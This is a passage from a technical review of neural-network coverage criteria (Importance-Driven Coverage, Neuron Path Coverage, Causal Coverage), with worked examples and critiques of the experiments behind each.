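Adding up relevance over the training set favours neurons that matter a little on most images over neurons that matter a lot on a few. For example, across MNIST's 60,000 training images, a neuron with a relevance of 10 on 100 unusual images and zero on the rest has a total of 1,000. A neuron with a relevance of 0.1 on every image has a total of 6,000, so it ranks higher. This is a serious problem for a testing method because testers often care most about unusual inputs.

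Relevance preserves the output score, so an image with a score of 20 contributes four times as much relevance as one with a score of 5. This adds to the problem because the images with the strongest scores have the most influence on which neurons are selected as important. Gerasimou and colleagues mention normalised relevance as an alternative but use the plain sum. They don't specify how the sum treats negative relevance. If it keeps the signs, a neuron that supports one class and opposes another could have a total near zero even though it matters to both.

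One possible remedy is to choose neurons separately for each class, since with ten digits and m = 6 there are too few neurons to have one per class. CriticalFuzz, a 2024 method included in Guo and colleagues' survey, has a criterion for neurons that inputs from one class activate strongly, but it measures importance by activation. *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) keeps relevance as the measure and selects neurons for each input before grouping them into paths.

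Another limitation is that DeepImportance uses relevance only to choose neurons that matter on the training set as a whole. IDC then counts combinations of their activations, regardless of whether the neurons matter on the test being run. A combination in which an important neuron is highly active can therefore count as covered even if a second neuron would have produced the same output without it.

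The relevance score can also rank a useless neuron highest. Suppose (1,1,1) were the only training input for the four-neuron network from the first section, and m were 1. With biases shared equally, IDC would track only the useless neuron h3 in its layer.

Some combinations may be impossible to reach. Suppose six neurons with two clusters each form three pairs, and the neurons in a pair always rise and fall together. Then only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 64 combinations can occur, and coverage can't exceed 12.5%. Gerasimou and colleagues suggest that combinations absent from training could represent edge cases. Some do, but a tester can't tell them from the impossible ones. The paper doesn't report how many combinations the training images reach, a count that would at least give a lower limit on how many are possible.

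*DeepKnowledge* (Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas, 2024), a later paper from the same group, gives a concrete example of this concern. It reports IDC of 3.12% on LeNet-4 with six neurons, compared with 58.8% in the original paper. A quarter of the MNIST test images gave the same 3.12% as the full set. If each neuron has two clusters, 3.12% is two of 64 combinations, and the 12.5% reported for four neurons is two of 16. Neurons that always rise and fall together would produce this pattern, but the paper doesn't explain why its result differs from the original.

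The new figures are also open to some doubt. *DeepKnowledge* has its own criterion, which counts combinations in the same way but selects neurons that respond similarly to the training data and to a different dataset. The paper reports 82.69% coverage under this criterion for one network on CIFAR-10, using 14 neurons. Fourteen neurons with at least two clusters each have at least 16,384 combinations, and 10,000 test images can cover at most 61% of them. Either the program did not follow the published formula, or one of the numbers is wrong.

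The selection in *DeepKnowledge* also depends heavily on which second dataset the tester uses. On LeNet-1, changing the second dataset from pictures of clothing to handwritten letters and digits raised the coverage achieved by the same test images from 30.23% to 71.43%. Missaoui and colleagues recommend a second dataset from the same broad category as the training data.

### Weights instead of a cut-off

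DeepImportance ignores neurons below its importance cut-off and counts all those above it equally. Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues (2023), in *Weight-based Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks*, use weights instead. They also replace single neurons with components, which are patterns of activation across a whole layer, extracted from the training data with standard statistical methods. In their experiments, they took two to five components from each of three layers and divided each component's values into up to five intervals.

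To get the weights, they build a Bayesian network, a set of linked probability tables that give the chance of each interval, given the intervals in the layer before. They disturb one component at a time and measure how much the probabilities in the Bayesian network change. The larger the change, the larger the component's weight w, and the weights add up to 1. Coverage is then

```
Σ  w × (intervals of the component that the tests reach / all its intervals)
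```

where the sum runs over all components, and an interval counts as reached if more than a tiny share of the tests fall into it. Suppose one component has a weight of 0.8 and another 0.2, with five intervals each. Tests that reach two intervals of the heavier component and all five of the lighter one score 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 52%. With equal weights they would score 70%.

The number of units stays manageable because each component adds its intervals to the total instead of multiplying it. Three layers with three components each, and five intervals per component, give 45 units. A second version of the criterion recovers some of the interactions by counting combinations of each interval with those in the previous layer. Components that rarely matter stay on the list, but one with a weight of 0.01 can lower coverage by at most one percentage point, even if no test exercises it.

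Alshareef and colleagues use the weights to guide the concolic search described for sign-sign coverage, so that it targets the unreached interval with the largest weight first. They report one run in detail, on a classifier of clothing images. Within 100 rounds, the weighted search reached three new intervals and found three adversarial examples, while the unweighted search reached two and found one. These numbers are too small to conclude much from.

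They also report that weighted coverage tends to be higher than unweighted coverage across their experiments. This is poor evidence that the tests are better, since the weights change the scale on which coverage is measured. The importance estimates come from perturbing the Bayesian network, a simplified statistical model of the classifier, so they are only as good as that model. Ablating the same components in the classifier itself would test the estimates.

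Guo, Tao and Huang (2024), in *Neuron importance-aware coverage analysis for deep neural network testing*, choose neurons as DeepImportance does, by their total contribution over the training set, but drop the combinations. They score each test input by how much the important neurons' behaviour differs from that in training. This builds on surprise coverage, an earlier criterion that divides the range of such scores into equal buckets and counts the buckets that the tests fill. According to their survey, one of their two new criteria covers the whole range and the other concentrates on the most surprising values.

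The number of buckets doesn't grow with the number of neurons, so the tester can keep more neurons. Each input also gets its own score, which helps the tester decide which images people should label. According to Guo, Tao and Huang, their measure improved accuracy in picking out error-revealing inputs by up to 14.7% over earlier measures of this kind. However, a bucket is harder to interpret than a combination of clusters. Two images can be equally surprising for unrelated reasons and fill the same bucket, and the tester can't tell much from an empty bucket about what kind of image is missing.

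None of these successors checks whether a neuron contributes on the test that covers it. DeepCon, a 2021 criterion that the survey also describes, comes closer. It multiplies a neuron's activation by the weight of each outgoing connection and counts the connection as covered only if the product exceeds a threshold on some test. In the four-neuron network, h3's connection to the output would never count, because its weight is zero. But like sign-sign coverage, DeepCon doesn't go beyond the next layer.

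## Neuron Path Coverage

Neuron Path Coverage (Xie et al., 2022) selects important neurons for each input and in every layer, whereas DeepImportance selects them once, in a single layer. Neuron Path Coverage is modelled on the paths through a program, which often correspond to recognisable pieces of logic, such as logging in or rejecting an invalid entry. Xie and colleagues want tests to exercise the different ways a network reaches its decisions, and they estimate those ways from the training data.

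### The critical decision path

The method first divides the value of the network's chosen output among the neurons of each layer, and each neuron's share is its relevance. In every layer, it selects neurons from the highest relevance down until their total relevance exceeds a fraction α of the output value. It never selects a neuron with negative relevance, which counts as evidence against the chosen class. The neurons selected across all layers form the input's critical decision path.

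Suppose the output value is 10 and the five neurons in a layer, A to E, have relevances of 5, 3, 2, 1 and -1. With α = 0.7, the path's total relevance in that layer must exceed 7, so the path contains A and B, which add up to 8. Raising α to 0.9 adds C, and raising it to 1 adds D.

Xie and colleagues define a path's width as the share of each layer's neurons that the path includes, averaged over the layers. A wide path is less likely to miss an important neuron but gives less information about the input. In their largest experiment, which used a VGG16 network for ten classes of ImageNet photographs, setting α = 1 gave a width of 98.8%, and paths for images from different classes were 97.9% alike. With α = 0.7, the width fell to 41.1%, and paths were 32.2% alike for images from different classes and 54.9% alike for images from the same class.

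### Abstract paths and the decision graph

Comparing every test with tens of thousands of training paths would take too long, so Xie and colleagues group the paths first. They sort the training images by predicted class and write each path as a list with one entry per neuron, 1 if the path includes the neuron and 0 if not. K-means then splits the lists for each class into k clusters. They hope that yellow and brown cats, for example, end up in different clusters if the network processes them differently.

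The next step merges the paths in each cluster into one abstract path. A neuron's weight is the share of the cluster's paths that include it, and the abstract path keeps the neurons whose weight exceeds a threshold β. Suppose a cluster has four images, whose paths in one layer are {A, B}, {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, D}. The weights are 1 for A, 0.75 for B, and 0.25 for C and D. With β = 0.7, the abstract path contains A and B.

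The decision graph is the collection of all abstract paths. The main experiments used four or seven clusters per class, so a network with ten classes had 40 or 70 abstract paths.

On a small MNIST network called SADL-1, paths from the same cluster were 70.8% alike on average. Paths from different clusters of the same digit were only 38.1% alike, about the same as paths from different digits (39.1%). Some gap is inevitable because k-means groups similar paths together. On the ImageNet network, however, clustering did not make paths more alike. They were 54.9% alike within a class and 54.6% within a cluster.

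The clusters also seem to be very uneven in size, judging by the averages. If SADL-1's four clusters were equal in size, only a quarter of the image pairs within a digit would share a cluster, and the average similarity for the whole digit would be about 46%, but Xie and colleagues report 62.8%. Unless the averages come from different samples of images, most images of a digit must belong to one large cluster.

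### Scoring a test suite

The structural version of the criterion compares the path of each test with all k abstract paths of the class that the network predicts. It does this one layer at a time, using the Jaccard similarity:

```
        number of neurons in both sets
J  =  ----------------------------------
       number of neurons in either set
```

If a test's path in one layer is {A, C, D} and the abstract path is {A, B}, they share one neuron out of four, so J = 0.25. The range from 0 to 1 is divided into m equal buckets, and the test fills the one that contains its similarity. With the 200 buckets used in the experiments, this is bucket 50. Coverage is then

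```
              buckets that at least one test fills
   ----------------------------------------------------------
    classes × clusters per class × layers × buckets per layer
```

The activation version has the same denominator but sorts tests into buckets by distance. For each cluster of the predicted class, it finds the training image whose path is most similar to the test's. It then measures the distance between the two images' activations on the neurons of the abstract path. If the abstract path has two neurons, with activations of 3.0 and 1.0 on the test and 2.4 and 1.8 on the training image, the differences are 0.6 and -0.8, and the straight-line distance is 1. The buckets run from 0 to an upper limit, which Xie and colleagues set at 2, so with 200 buckets this test fills bucket 100.

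The published formulas don't count the most unusual tests. A test fills no similarity bucket in a layer if its path there shares no neuron with the abstract path, because the lowest bucket starts just above zero. A test whose distance exceeds the upper limit also fills no bucket. This conflicts with the stated aim of finding inputs that trigger logic the network never learned. The software may treat these cases differently, for example by putting them in the end buckets.

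The formulas also limit the coverage a test suite can reach. A test fills at most one bucket per layer for each cluster of its predicted class, so with ten classes and 200 buckets, each test adds at most 1/2,000 to the total. The 1,000-image suites in the experiments therefore couldn't exceed 50% coverage, however varied the images were.

Even an unlimited test suite may be unable to reach 100% coverage. If a layer has ten neurons and three belong to the abstract path, the similarity is a fraction with a numerator from 0 to 3 and a denominator from 3 to 10. It can take only 19 different values above zero, so at least 181 of the layer's 200 buckets must stay empty. Larger layers allow many more values, but the tester still can't tell an impossible bucket from one that needs another test.

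### Silencing the path

Xie and colleagues used ablation to test directly whether the neurons on the critical decision path affect the output, a test DeepImportance lacked for its chosen neurons. For every training image, they set all the neurons on the path to zero and checked whether the predicted class changed. They then restored those neurons and set all the others to zero instead. The table gives the results for α = 0.7.

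| Network | Images | Width of path | Predictions changed, path silenced | Predictions changed, rest silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADL-1 | MNIST | 9.3% | 89.3% | 9.6% |
| SADL-2 | CIFAR-10 | 20.9% | 100% | 0% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 10.2% | 100% | 12.1% |
| AlexNet | House numbers | 23.0% | 100% | 2.1% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet, ten classes | 41.1% | 99.3% | 12.5% |

The results in the last column are more impressive. On SADL-2, about a fifth of the neurons in each layer were enough to preserve every prediction. On the ImageNet network, however, the effect of silencing the neurons outside the path was still 13.2% at α = 0.9, when the path included about two thirds of the neurons. The range of 0% to 3% given in the paper's text is therefore too favourable.

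Silencing the path itself is a less demanding test. In the last layer before the output, a neuron's relevance is its activation times its weight into the chosen output, apart from the bias. Removing neurons that supply more than 70% of the output value will therefore cut that value by more than 70%, whatever happens in earlier layers. Xie and colleagues silenced the path in all layers at once, so the last layer could account for most of the changed predictions. Silencing the path one layer at a time would show whether the method also selects important neurons in earlier layers. The experiment also didn't silence an equal number of highly active neurons for comparison, so it can't show how much selecting by relevance improves on selecting by activation.

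Another experiment divided each layer's part of the path into fifths by relevance and silenced one fifth at a time. On every network, silencing the more relevant fifths had a larger effect, which supports the ranking, but the size of the effect varied widely. Silencing the top fifth, roughly 4% of each layer in both cases, changed 97.94% of predictions on the CIFAR-10 VGG16 but only 9.13% on SADL-2.

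Xie and colleagues conclude that all the neurons on SADL-2's paths are important, but redundancy seems to explain the results better. Silencing any one fifth of these neurons changed at most 9.13% of predictions, while silencing all five fifths together changed every prediction. The neurons h1 and h2 in the four-neuron network are redundant in the same way, since removing either one has no effect but removing both does. Relevance put SADL-2's redundant neurons on the path, but ablating neurons one at a time would probably have missed them.

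The share of changed predictions is an imperfect measure of importance. On SADL-1, silencing the top fifth of the path changed 99.13% of predictions, while silencing the whole path at the same α changed only 95.8%, possibly because a badly damaged network predicts the same class for nearly every input. With ten classes, that prediction is right about a tenth of the time.

Abstract paths did well in the same kind of test, with the same neurons silenced for every image in a cluster. On SADL-2, with seven clusters per class and β = 0.9, the abstract paths included 5.4% of the neurons. Silencing them changed 98.2% of predictions, while silencing the rest changed 1.6%. Results were much worse in other settings. With one cluster per class and the same β, silencing AlexNet's abstract paths changed 50.9% of predictions, and silencing the rest changed 37.6%. Xie and colleagues recommend using these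 ablation results to choose α, β and k, so the figures for tuned settings make the method look somewhat better than it is.

### Suites with errors and suites with biased outputs

To test whether coverage responds to mistakes, Xie and colleagues replaced 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 7% or 10% of 1,000 test images with images that the network misclassified. This kept the suite the same size, avoiding the problem in the experiment on sign-sign coverage and added digits. They used both ordinary errors and adversarial examples, and averaged the results over five runs.

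Both versions of Neuron Path Coverage usually rose as the share of errors grew. Importance-Driven Coverage, calculated with 12 neurons from one layer, rose less steadily, with irregular changes on ordinary errors for AlexNet and on adversarial examples for three of the five networks. K-multisection coverage fell on three networks as adversarial examples replaced ordinary images.

A plausible reason for the advantage is that if a network mistakes a dog for a cat, the dog's path is compared with the abstract paths for cats, and it probably has a degree of similarity to them that few correctly classified images have. But the results are hard to judge because the paper rescales each criterion's changes by their own range, so a rise of a tenth of a percentage point in one criterion can look as large as a rise of ten points in another. The paper also used a reimplementation of Importance-Driven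 Coverage, since the original software didn't support the networks being tested.

The next experiment tested whether coverage is higher when a suite's predictions are spread evenly over the classes. Xie and colleagues altered images with adversarial attacks to produce between 48 and 171 suites per network, then calculated the correlation between coverage and evenness. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship. These are the results for suites of 500 images.

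| Network | Importance-Driven Coverage | Activation version | Structural version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SADL-1 | -0.707 | 0.340 | 0.870 |
| SADL-2 | 0.473 | 0.584 | 0.817 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.210 | 0.141 | 0.821 |
| AlexNet | 0.931 | 0.908 | 0.974 |
| Average as printed | 0.227 | 0.893 | 0.871 |
| Average of the four values | 0.227 | 0.493 | 0.871 |

The printed average for the activation version is wrong. The paper makes a similar error for suites of 100 images, where it prints 0.601 but the four values average 0.303. Importance-Driven Coverage averages 0.298 on these small suites, so the activation version has practically no advantage over it there. The structural version does better, averaging 0.612, although its correlation on VGG16 was slightly negative.

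The structural version does well partly because of its formula. Each bucket belongs to one predicted class, so a suite whose images all receive the same label can fill at most a tenth of the buckets in a ten-class network, while a suite with more varied labels can fill more. Dividing the buckets by class doesn't guarantee a high correlation, since the activation version does the same and performs less well. Still, a tester who only wants varied predictions could count the predicted labels directly, without examining any neurons.

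The extra computation is moderate. For 1,000 images, the structural version took 8.83 seconds on SADL-1 and 119.75 seconds on the ImageNet network, and the activation version took 10.25 and 203.24 seconds. Importance-Driven Coverage was faster, at 1.11 and 13.21 seconds, because it uses a single layer. These times exclude preparation, which includes finding the path of every training image. On the CIFAR-10 VGG16, finding 1,000 paths took 35.10 seconds, so a one-time pass over the 50,000 training images would take about half an hour.

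Xie and colleagues limit their method to classifiers because, they say, relevance doesn't support networks that predict a number. But Gerasimou and colleagues had already used relevance on a network that predicts steering angles. The more basic obstacle is that Neuron Path Coverage groups its paths by predicted class, and a network that predicts steering angles doesn't output classes.

### What counts as a path

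Unlike a path through a program, where each step leads to the next, a critical decision path does not record which neurons feed into which others, and its neurons may not be connected.

Suppose the output value is 10, α is 0.7, and a layer has four neurons with relevances of 4, 4, 1 and 1. The path takes the two neurons with relevance 4. In the layer before, neuron u is the only input to the two neurons with relevance 1, so it receives a relevance of 2. Eight other neurons feed the two neurons on the path and receive 1 each. Neuron u therefore has the highest relevance in its layer and joins the path first, although it has no connection to the path's neurons in the next layer.

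The relevance calculation finds how much relevance each connection passes back, so the criterion could also track connections. But Xie and colleagues add up these amounts for each neuron and keep only the totals. They contrast their method with DeepPath, a 2019 criterion that follows connections between neurons but doesn't check whether those neurons are relevant to the decision.

The score departs further from path coverage. Guo and colleagues' survey describes the structural version as the proportion of unique critical decision paths that a suite exercises, but the published formula counts buckets of similarity. For example, if a network has ten classes and four clusters per class, 40 tests that each follow a different abstract path exactly would score 100% by the usual meaning of path coverage, but at most 2% under the formula. Filling the remaining buckets would require tests at every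 level of similarity to each abstract path, in every layer.

Different paths can also count as the same. Tests with the paths {A, C, D} and {B, C, D} both have a similarity of 0.25 to the abstract path {A, B}, so the second test adds no coverage in that layer. The coverage unit is a degree of difference from the training data, as in surprise coverage, from which Xie and colleagues took the buckets. This keeps the number of units finite, but a tester who finds an empty bucket learns only that no test was, say, 37% similar to a certain group of images, not which neurons to exercise.

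### The critique of critical pathways

A set of neurons can preserve a prediction even if the network did not originally use that set to make it. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* for an older method of finding paths, which looks for a small group of neurons that gives the same response when all the others are removed. Removing an active neuron can switch on another that was silent, so the group that remains may rely on neurons that had no part in the original computation.

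To show how badly pruning can select neurons, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a program that removes the least important neurons but never removes a silent one. They ran it on VGG16 with 1,000 ImageNet images until a tenth of the neurons remained. About 69% of the remaining neurons had been silent on the original image. They designed this program to fail, but an existing method that learns how strongly to weight each neuron also selected silent neurons, which made up about 8% of the selection in its better version. Khakzar and colleagues recommend choosing neurons by their contribution to the response instead, measured by either gradient times activation or an average of gradients taken as the activations rise from zero.

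Neuron Path Coverage selects neurons by their estimated contribution, so the main criticism doesn't apply to it. A silent neuron contributes nothing to the next layer, and the basic relevance rule gives it a score of zero. However, an implementation that distributes the relevance of biases can give credit to a silent neuron, as it did to s in the four-neuron network. The critique also weakens the ablation evidence a little, because preserving the prediction after silencing all other neurons isn't enough to identify the neurons that produced it.

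A more serious concern is the relevance score itself. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) tested a range of methods that pass a score back through the network by modified rules, including layer-wise relevance propagation. It found that the explanations from all of them except DeepLIFT didn't depend on the weights of later layers. If this were true of critical decision paths, the neurons chosen in early layers would reflect what is in the image but not how the network uses it to decide.

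How far this applies depends on the relevance rule. Khakzar and colleagues single out one variant, α1β0, whose results stay the same when the network's weights are replaced with random ones. (This α is unrelated to the α above.) DeepImportance uses a rule that is close to gradient times activation in ReLU networks, and the gradient depends on later weights. Xie and colleagues don't specify which rule they use. They find that images from different classes have different paths, but this doesn't show whether the problem applies to their rule, because different images would activate different neurons anyway.

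A simple check would be to compute the path twice for the same image, once from the predicted class's score and once from another class's score. If the early layers' sets hardly changed, they would provide little information about the decision.

### Later versions

Two paths with different neurons can represent the same concept, for instance if several neurons respond to stripes. In *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing*, Huang, Sun and colleagues therefore compare descriptions of neurons. Their 2024 tool, NSGen, generates a short phrase for each neuron from the image regions that activate it most. It selects the influential neurons for an image, joins their phrases into a text, and does the same for an altered copy of the image. If the two texts differ enough in meaning, the tool counts the copy as a new decision path. NSGen triggered 21.4% to 61.2% more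 faults than the best earlier coverage criterion in the comparison. However, any mistakes in the phrases affect its results, and two neurons with the same phrase may still affect the output differently.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCNP*, use paths mainly to produce tests. Their method builds decision paths from the distribution of neuron outputs on the training data. It then picks a starting image that is easy to move towards a chosen path and alters it until its path lines up with the target. The target also determines the label the altered image should receive. Testers therefore have a specific path to aim for, which a similarity bucket doesn't give them. Liu and colleagues report that DeepCNP finds more defects than earlier methods and describe it as testing all of a model's decision logic. But the paths come from the training data, so they can't cover decision logic that no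 training image triggered. Building paths from neuron outputs also seems to bring back the problem that an active neuron may not matter.

The Markov-model criterion of Shi, Yin and Shi (2025), in *Markov model based coverage testing of deep learning software systems*, keeps relevance and adds information about how critical neurons follow one another. A Markov chain is a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to another. Shi and colleagues build one chain from the critical neurons on the training data and another from those on the tests, then compare the two tables of probabilities by their KL divergence. This is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

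```
KL(P, Q)  =  Σ  P(i) · ln( P(i) / Q(i) )
```

Suppose that in training a state leads to each of two others half the time, while in the tests it leads to them 90% and 10% of the time. The divergence is 0.51 with the training probabilities as P and 0.37 with the test probabilities as P, so the direction of the comparison matters. If the two distributions are identical, the divergence is zero.

Shi and colleagues report that their coverage value rises as a suite includes more classes, and that suites with higher values tend to reveal more faults. Their criterion comes closer than the Jaccard buckets to describing a sequence, since the probabilities link one state to the next. But a transition is still a statistical pattern of neurons being critical together, and a frequent move from one neuron to another doesn't establish that the first affects the second. Divergence also has no fixed maximum,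 so testers can't use it to work out what share of the work remains, as they could with a coverage percentage.

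## Causal Coverage, which infers cause and effect from activations

Causal Coverage is meant to measure whether one neuron affects another, which the Markov chains of Shi and colleagues can't establish. Ji, Ma and colleagues introduced it in *CC: Causality-Aware Coverage Criterion for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), arguing that earlier criteria can't represent how one neuron influences later ones. They apply statistical tests to neuron activations to infer which neurons affect which, then score a test suite by the new causal relations it provides. Ji's doctoral thesis, *Causality-Driven Interpretation and Inspection of Deep Learning Systems* (2025), describes the score as measuring how well a suite exercises "inferred causal relations among neurons".

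### A conditional independence test

Causal discovery means working out from data which variables affect which. One family of methods uses conditional independence tests, which check whether two variables still vary together when a third stays the same.

Suppose a network classifies photographs of vehicles. In one layer, one neuron responds to wheels and another responds to windows. Neuron y, in the next layer, receives input from the window neuron but not the wheel neuron. Other neurons also feed y, so its activity doesn't always match the window neuron's. The table shows how often y is active in 100 photographs.

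| Photographs | y active when wheel neuron is active | y active when wheel neuron is silent |
|---|---|---|
| All | 34 of 50 (68%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| Window neuron active | 32 of 40 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Window neuron silent | 2 of 10 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |

Across all the photographs, y is active about twice as often when the wheel neuron is active, but only because wheels and windows tend to appear in the same pictures. Among photographs with the same window neuron state, y is active equally often whether or not the wheel neuron is active, so a causal discovery method would draw no arrow from the wheel neuron to y. Real counts are rarely this neat, so a statistical test is needed to check whether any remaining difference is larger than chance would produce.

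Researchers normally use these tests to check a causal graph that might be wrong. A textbook chapter from Manning describes a loop of proposing a graph, trying to refute it with data, and revising it if the data refute it. In a neural network the connections are known, so the graph isn't in doubt. Causal Coverage therefore uses the graph as a fixed reference and measures how much of it the test suite reveals.

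### From independence tests to a score

Causal discovery without prior knowledge would take far too long. *Causal Discovery with Fewer Conditional Independence Tests* (2024) presents an algorithm for which, in certain cases, the number of tests grows no faster than the fifth power of the number of variables. A layer of 120 neurons followed by one of 84 has 204 variables, and the fifth power of 204 is about 350 billion.

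In an ordinary layered network, influence runs only forwards, so knowing the layers removes most of this work. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies Causal Coverage to language models and takes the reference graph from the wiring, with edges only between adjacent layers. For the two layers above, this leaves 10,080 edges to test, the same as the number of pairs in sign-sign coverage.

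Sorting the test inputs into groups, as in the table, doesn't work at this scale. Each neuron in the first layer has 119 neighbours, which have 2^119 combinations of states even if each is only on or off, so almost every group would contain one input or none.

In Ren and colleagues' account, the method gets around this by recomputing part of the network. To test the edge from neuron x to neuron y, it replaces the activations of the other k neurons that feed y and calculates

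```
y' = f_y(x, v1', v2', ..., vk')
```

where f_y is the function the network uses to compute y, and v1' to vk' are the replacement values. It then tests whether x and y' are independent. If the replacement values are unrelated to x, any dependence between x and y' must come from the connection between the two neurons. The wheel neuron would correctly show no effect on y.

Coverage is then

```
    edges in the wiring that the independence tests also find
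    ---------------------------------------------------------
                    all edges in the wiring
```

If three neurons feed two others, there are six edges, and a test suite that reveals three of them scores 50%. Guo and colleagues describe the criterion slightly differently, as checking which causal edges the tests can falsify. The two descriptions agree if falsifying an edge means disproving the assumption that x and y are independent.

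According to their survey, the criterion, unlike Neuron Path Coverage, needs no training data and works for networks that predict numbers as well as for classifiers. However, the tester must choose some settings.

### Natural, adversarial and backdoored inputs

Ji and colleagues evaluated the criterion on varied real-world inputs, adversarial examples and backdoored inputs. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training, such as classifying any image with a small yellow square in the corner as a cat. Backdoored inputs suit this criterion because the square may activate connections that are inactive for ordinary images.

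Ji and colleagues report that Causal Coverage outperformed earlier criteria in various settings at "moderate cost". Their code runs on CIFAR-10 by default. It also reuses software from DeepGauge and surprise coverage, so the earlier criteria probably included some from both.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue against assuming that a suite of adversarial examples should always have higher coverage than an ordinary one. A suite of only unusual cases may reveal many faults while exercising less of the network. Higher Causal Coverage on adversarial examples would therefore count in the criterion's favor only if those examples bring out new relations between neurons.

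Ren and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested Causal Coverage and several other criteria on language models including BERT, GPT-2 and T5. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with noise, which suggests that the criteria respond mainly to novelty. But this figure is for all the criteria together, so Causal Coverage may have done better or worse.

Ren and colleagues considered only criteria whose running time grows polynomially with model size, and they computed Causal Coverage on three layers. Even three layers can require a great many tests, since a single step from 768 neurons to 3,072 in the smallest version of GPT-2 has about 2.4 million connections.

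### What inference adds to intervention

Statistical discovery is most useful when the causal structure is unknown or experiments are difficult. Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) infer causes from observations in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* because the causal graph of a real driving system is often unknown. In a neural network, the causal structure is known and experiments are easy. If the connection from x to y has a weight of 3 and x rises by 2, we can calculate without statistics that the sum entering y rises by 6. Effects across several layers are harder to read from the weights, but ablation can measure them.

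Causal Coverage, as Ren and colleagues describe it, already includes a kind of intervention. The method sets neurons to chosen values to produce y', so y' need not occur on any test. An edge found this way is better evidence of cause and effect than a covered pair in sign-sign coverage, where changes elsewhere in the layer may have caused the effect.

The best argument for adding statistics is that they describe the test suite. A large weight shows that x can affect y, but not that the tests ever used the connection. If x had the same activation on every test, the independence test would find no dependence between x and y and the edge would stay uncovered, so the tester would know to look for inputs that vary x.

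Inference may also be useful for components that aren't directly connected. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) infers graphs over 64 features, which are patterns in a language model's activations that often correspond to recognisable concepts. The paper builds a graph of between 226 and 260 edges for each of three sets of reasoning questions. The graph for ARC-Challenge is fairly flat, the one for StrategyQA has clear hubs, and the one for LogiQA looks most like a chain. If these differences are real, they reflect the questions as well as the model.

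The main argument against statistical inference is that it depends on the sample. In the four-neuron network from the first section, s = ReLU(1 - 2·h1 - 2·h2), so h1 affects s. If a tester runs all eight possible inputs, s is 1 on two of the four where h1 is 0 and on none of the four where h1 is 1. Replacing h2 with values that are 0 and 1 equally often gives the same counts. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 43% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables. The usual limit is 5%, so the edge from h1 to s wouldn't count as covered even though the tester has tried every input.

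If the tester ran each input three times, the figure would fall to 1.4% and the edge would count. But the network always gives the same output for the same input, so the repeats add no information. An implementation could remove exact duplicates, but near-duplicates would cause much the same problem. *Causal Test Adequacy* (Foster, Wild and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar difficulty with ordinary software, where a statistical causal test can fail for lack of data even if the program is correct.

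Adding tests can also remove an edge. Suppose that in the first 40 tests, y' is active on 14 of the 20 tests where x is active and on 6 of the 20 where x is silent. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 2.6%, so the edge counts. In the next 40 tests, other neurons have more influence on y', and it is active on 10 of 20 in both groups. The totals become 24 of 40 and 16 of 40, the p-value rises to about 12%, and the edge no longer counts.

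Kim and colleagues argue that coverage should never fall when tests are added to a suite. Causal Coverage could meet this requirement by keeping every edge once it has been found, which would fit Ji and colleagues' emphasis on "new" relations. But the score could then depend on the order in which the tests are run. Kim and colleagues found this problem in Neural Coverage, a criterion based on how much neurons' activations vary, alone and together. When they updated its score only when it increased, changing the order of the tests lowered the score by up to 10.42%.

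Chance can also make edges appear where none exist. With a 5% limit, about 50 of every 1,000 connections with zero weight would count as covered, unless the tester tightens the limit to allow for the number of tests. A tester could at least remove these connections from the list, since they are easy to find by reading the weights.

Like sign-sign coverage, Causal Coverage can count an effect on the next layer that never reaches the decision. In the four-neuron network, a large and varied enough test suite would cover the edge from the input c to h3, although h3 can't influence the output.

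A tester could combine the two approaches by using statistics to propose edges and intervention to check them. *EDGE* (2026) does this to trace errors in groups of cooperating language-model agents. It builds a graph of statistical associations between errors, narrows it to plausible causes, and tests these by intervention. An edge enters the validated graph only if its measured effect exceeds a threshold. *EDGE* uses this graph to explain errors, but by default it detects them with a larger graph that also includes the stronger untested associations. This suggests that an association can help with prediction before it is shown to be causal.

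For a neural network, the equivalent would be to find the edges that a suite exercises, then rerun a test with each one blocked to see whether the output changes. This would limit the compute-heavy reruns to connections that the suite has used. Like ablating neurons one at a time, it would still miss redundant connections.

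## How the four criteria compare and whether they find faults

The table compares the four criteria for image classifiers, with unit counts for the example settings used earlier.

| | Sign-sign coverage | Importance-Driven Coverage | Neuron Path Coverage | Causal Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers | Combinations of activation clusters in one layer | Buckets of similarity or distance to typical paths, in every layer | Connections between neighbouring layers |
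| How it measures importance | One neuron changes sign, the rest of its layer doesn't, and a neuron in the next layer does | Relevance, added up over the training set | Relevance on each input | Statistical dependence between two neurons |
| Must the effect reach the output? | No, only the next layer | Estimated on training images, not on the test | Estimated on each test | No, only the next layer |
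| Number of units | 10,080 for layers of 120 and 84 neurons | 64 to 486 with six neurons | 8,000 per layer with ten classes, four clusters per class and 200 buckets | 10,080 for layers of 120 and 84 neurons |
| Training data needed | None | All training images | All training images, sorted by predicted class | None |

An outside tester who has the network but not its training data could use only sign-sign coverage or Causal Coverage. None of the four criteria involves changing a neuron during a test to see whether the network's output changes.

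### Three properties of a coverage criterion

Kim and colleagues argue that any coverage criterion should have three properties. Adding tests should never lower the score, the order of the tests should make no difference, and the score should have a known maximum so that testers can tell when to stop. In symbols, the first property is

```
if suite X is part of suite Y, then coverage(X) ≤ coverage(Y)
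```

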